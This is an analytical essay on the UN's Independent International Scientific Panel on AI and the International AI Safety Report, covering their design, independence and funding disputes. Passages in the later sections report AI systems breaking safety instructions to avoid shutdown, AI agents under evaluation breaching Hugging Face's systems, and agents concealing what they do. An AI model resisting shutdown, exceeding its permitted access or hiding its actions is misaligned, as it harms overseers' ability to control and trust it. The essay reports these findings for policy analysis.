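The 2024 report raised the problem of keeping China involved, and described the network of safety institutes as robust because its members were friendly. The International AI Safety Report now falls short of the 2024 report's minimum condition because of the United States, which had been due to host the network's first meeting. The damage to the science is probably small. American academics helped write the 2026 edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 18 companies and other industry bodies that reviewed it, though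 none of the large Chinese developers was. The political loss is greater, because the US government has the most power over the leading AI companies and has not accepted the findings.

The report also lacked a permanent host when the second edition appeared. The UK government commissioned that edition too, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), and holds the copyright. Nine of the secretariat's 14 listed members now work at the British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and five at Mila, the Quebec AI research institute with which Bengio is affiliated. Britain therefore bears at least a good part of the cost through its staff. The arrangement has produced reports on time and kept governments out of the text, which some permanent organisations fail to do. But it relies on one government's willingness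 to pay and on one scientist's reputation, and a permanent host was meant to reduce the report's dependence on both.

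## The UN scientific panel created in 2025, compared with the report

A year after the 2024 report came out, UN member states created a scientific panel quite unlike the one it recommended. Pouget and colleagues wanted governments to help write a UN report over several years. Under resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025, 40 experts write a report every year, and no government reviews or approves it.

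### The terms of the resolution

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the panel's rules. The experts serve in a personal capacity for three years. They publish one report a year summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can add thematic briefs when they see a need. The annual report must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. States excluded military AI from the panel's work. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must continue to do so. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

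The General Assembly appoints the members from a list that the Secretary-General draws up after an open call. After that, governments can only comment. The panel's two co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. The panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of at most two days.

States may also decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference when they review the Global Digital Compact in 2027. The panel's first full report is due only months before that review. Governments can't change the report, but if enough of them dislike it, they could let the panel lapse.

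### The dispute over government influence

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University calls "arduous" in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the main dispute in the CFR article on the panel. The bloc wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and some link to the panel through which they could guide its administration and governance. Countries of the Global North fervently opposed any channel for government influence.

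Two of the drafts fit this account. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, from June 2025, asked the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by member states. The clause was gone by the fourth revision, in July, but returned in the final resolution. The developing countries' bloc thus seems to have won something on nominations but very little on guidance, unless one counts the increase in briefings to the Assembly from one a year to as many as two.

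Negotiators agreed much more easily that the panel needed protection from technology companies. The June draft only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The July draft, also published by the United Nations, made disclosure compulsory and allowed no more than two members to share an affiliation. The limit on nationality came after the July draft.

Neither these drafts nor Oweke's account mentions the Simon Institute or Estier, so any part they had in designing the panel is unclear.

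States left the new panel's rules of procedure open. In the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, a plenary of all member states decides these rules. Oweke writes that negotiators could not agree on detailed principles for the new panel and adopted a vague resolution out of expediency. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to write the rules they will then administer, including how to review drafts and what to do when members disagree.

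### How far the design departs from the 2024 advice

| | What the 2024 report advised for the UN | What states decided in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Benefits and a wide range of risks | Opportunities, risks and impacts, except military ones |
| Timing | A cycle of several years | A report every year, with briefs in between |
| Choice of topics | States negotiate them | The panel chooses within its mandate |
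| Drafting | Scientists and officials together | Scientists alone |
| Approval | Modelled on the IPCC, where governments approve the summary | None |
| Working groups | Separate groups for different subjects | The panel may set them up as needed |
| Separate report on advanced AI | A formal agreement with its host | No mention |

For the panel, states took the broad subject matter from the report's first recommendation, and the yearly timing and control by scientists from its second. The result resembles the option the report described as most viable if only one process were possible, a single UN-led scientific report.

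States kept negotiation but moved it to a later stage. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, are to hold consultations among governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The July draft went further, providing for formal negotiations on a declaration. In both versions, diplomats negotiate a political text rather than the scientific one. This avoids much of the trouble the IPCC has with its summaries, but it also loses the benefit Pouget and colleagues valued most, that officials accept a finding because they helped to write it.

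To recover some of this, Fournier-Tombs suggests that national bodies could assess AI risks in their own countries and report the results to the UN, as states already do for epidemics and civil aviation. Governments would then contribute evidence without having a say in the conclusions. But the quality of such reports varies a good deal between countries, and many governments have nobody who could write one.

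### Whether governments accept the panel

The panel's first year tests Pouget and colleagues' warning that a UN process led by scientists could lose legitimacy and play down risk.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them. The General Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against, and that Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but saw a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. The United States objected to the panel itself as an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

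The support was broad, but 72 of the UN's 193 members cast no vote, and approving a list of scientists does not commit a government to accepting their findings. The American objection is the most serious because, by the panel's own figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. The choice of a scientist-led panel probably did not cause this objection. A government that thinks the UN should not assess AI would hardly have preferred UN diplomats approving each line, and under the IPCC's consensus rule it could have delayed the text.

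The panel's membership had to give developing countries some of the representation that government control would have given them. The 40 members include 19 women, and their countries include Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Uganda, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. But nationality is only a partial guide to whose experience the panel draws on. The United Nations' *Panel Members* shows that the members from Burkina Faso, Egypt, Iran, Nigeria, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal all hold posts at universities in Europe or North America.

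The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) counts it among several large AI meetings held within about six weeks, so it had to compete for ministers' attention. The panel had released its preliminary report on 1 July, so delegations had five days to read nearly 60 pages. It published the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page offers the full text only in English and French. The panel expected more than 30 of its members in Geneva, where delegates could question them. Questioning them is useful, especially for governments that take no part in other AI talks, but it gives an official much less of a stake in the findings than months of drafting would.

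### Whether the panel played down the risks

The other half of the warning has held up badly so far. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading;
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- the economy;
- security, systems and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
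- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

Despite this breadth, the panel is blunt about advanced AI. It says the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Had diplomats approved the text line by line, they would probably have softened some of this.

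The broad scope still limits the panel's depth somewhat. Its members had three months between their first meeting and publication, in which they held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. They call the result a baseline for later work. But the breadth lets them report harms that a study of frontier systems might miss. In one example, because of an error in a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, a patient was told that their intravenous antibiotics were insecticides.

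When the panel does say less about risk, it is often because of the mandate that governments negotiated. Its report leaves out autonomous weapons and treats military chemical and biological misuse as outside its remit. It does cover such misuse by private groups, and says that AI is lowering the expertise needed but that the actual extent of the risk is poorly understood.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was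 more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not take uncertainty about the risk as a sign that these systems will stay controllable.

A UN body thus assessed a serious incident in the same season it occurred, a speed Pouget and colleagues had expected only from a separate body. But Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, and the panel released this one as an advance unedited version.

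### Bengio's two roles

Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report at a session in India on 20 February 2026, as Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) records. On 3 March, the UN panel's members elected him co-chair alongside Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

The 2024 report recommended that the two processes share experts, but warned against delay and pressure to harmonise findings. Delay isn't a problem, since neither report needs approval from the other process. Harmonisation is harder to rule out because the two share a leader, Bengio, though he has less power at the UN. He has the final word on the International AI Safety Report, while the panel's report needs broad agreement among 40 people, most of whom do not work mainly on the dangers of advanced AI.

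Having two reports is useful partly because governments can check one against the other. If both warn about loss of control, a government has less reason to treat the second warning as independent confirmation when the same scientist led both. A government that distrusts Bengio can also dismiss both at once. Choosing a different chair for one of them when his term ends would address both problems with few drawbacks.

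The panel and the International AI Safety Report have weak formal ties. The resolution doesn't mention the report. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, a co-lead of one of the Geneva sessions counted the report among efforts that had been "largely moving in isolation" and called for more coherence. The two processes share a leader but lack the written agreement that Pouget and colleagues thought would define what each was for.

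### Disputes over the panel's independence

Two days after the Dialogue began, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not established its independence from states or industry. Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism did not come from opponents of the panel.

They thought it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's findings as they do the IPCC's summaries. The resolution includes no step for this, the panel says it exercised "full discretion" over the content, and the United Nations says the findings are not subject to its review or approval.

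The secretariat's role is less settled. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates it, and Tucker and colleagues want a firewall because that office has its own policy aims. Oweke says member states had been unwilling to give that office the job and wanted to use the expertise of many UN bodies. The UN replies that the secretariat supports the panel without directing its scientific work. The three people who helped to edit and draft the preliminary report answered to the panel on its content and to the UN University on administrative matters. That arrangement is a sensible precaution, but it depends on the panel having time to notice when staff shape a text.

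Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of company influence, since four members work mainly for large American technology firms. The members' page lists people at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The limit of two members per affiliation stops any one firm from dominating but doesn't limit how many members come from the industry as a whole. The UN's defence is that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests. There is also a practical reason to include industry employees, since companies hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI.

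But Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations of interest in the preliminary report, so outsiders can't check them. They point out that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps its own confidential and has a committee review them. The UN panel could adopt either practice without asking governments for a new resolution.

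Funding raises a similar problem. States told the Secretary-General to support the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI within existing resources, which left the panel dependent on donations. The panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund and says it could not have done its work without them, but it gives no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues want pooled funding so that no government's donation can be tied to a particular piece of work, though they do not claim that anyone has captured the panel.

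Their objection to the contents directly conflicts with the 2024 warning. They complain that the panel emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the harms that existing systems already cause, which matches the research interests of some of its best-known members. This seems overstated, because the report covers languages, children and work at length. The panel says it focused on "some of the most pressing" issues, but this does not explain how it ranked them. The report also does not show where the panel's members disagreed. It describes gaps in the evidence and some conflicting results, such as falling employment among young American workers in exposed jobs and almost no effect in Denmark, but it presents its findings as a broad consensus.

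### The argument about concentrated power

The preliminary report documents how few actors control advanced AI. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, and 91% of notable models came from the private sector. The panel warns that this concentration could enable authoritarian capture and weaken democratic accountability.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, accepts the panel's warning about AI concentration but thinks the panel's report would make the problem worse. The panel encourages countries to build AI infrastructure and attract private investment. A country that does so may own its data centres but still run them on Nvidia chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models. McNeil also criticises the panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute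 control over these resources.

The panel can answer part of this from its own report, which says that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over them. The report suggests that coalitions of countries pool their resources. It also notes that a developer cannot revoke access to a model whose weights anyone can download, but that people can strip the safeguards from such a model. On redistribution, the UN replies that the panel does not prescribe policy, and telling states to break up companies would clearly exceed the panel's mandate.

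That reply would be stronger if the panel had kept to it throughout. The panel writes that "proactive investment is needed" to serve more languages and cultures, and that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General "may help" poorer countries. Though mild, these suggestions favour spreading AI more widely, and the panel offers nothing comparable on limiting the power of the firms that supply it. A more neutral report would set out the evidence on both.
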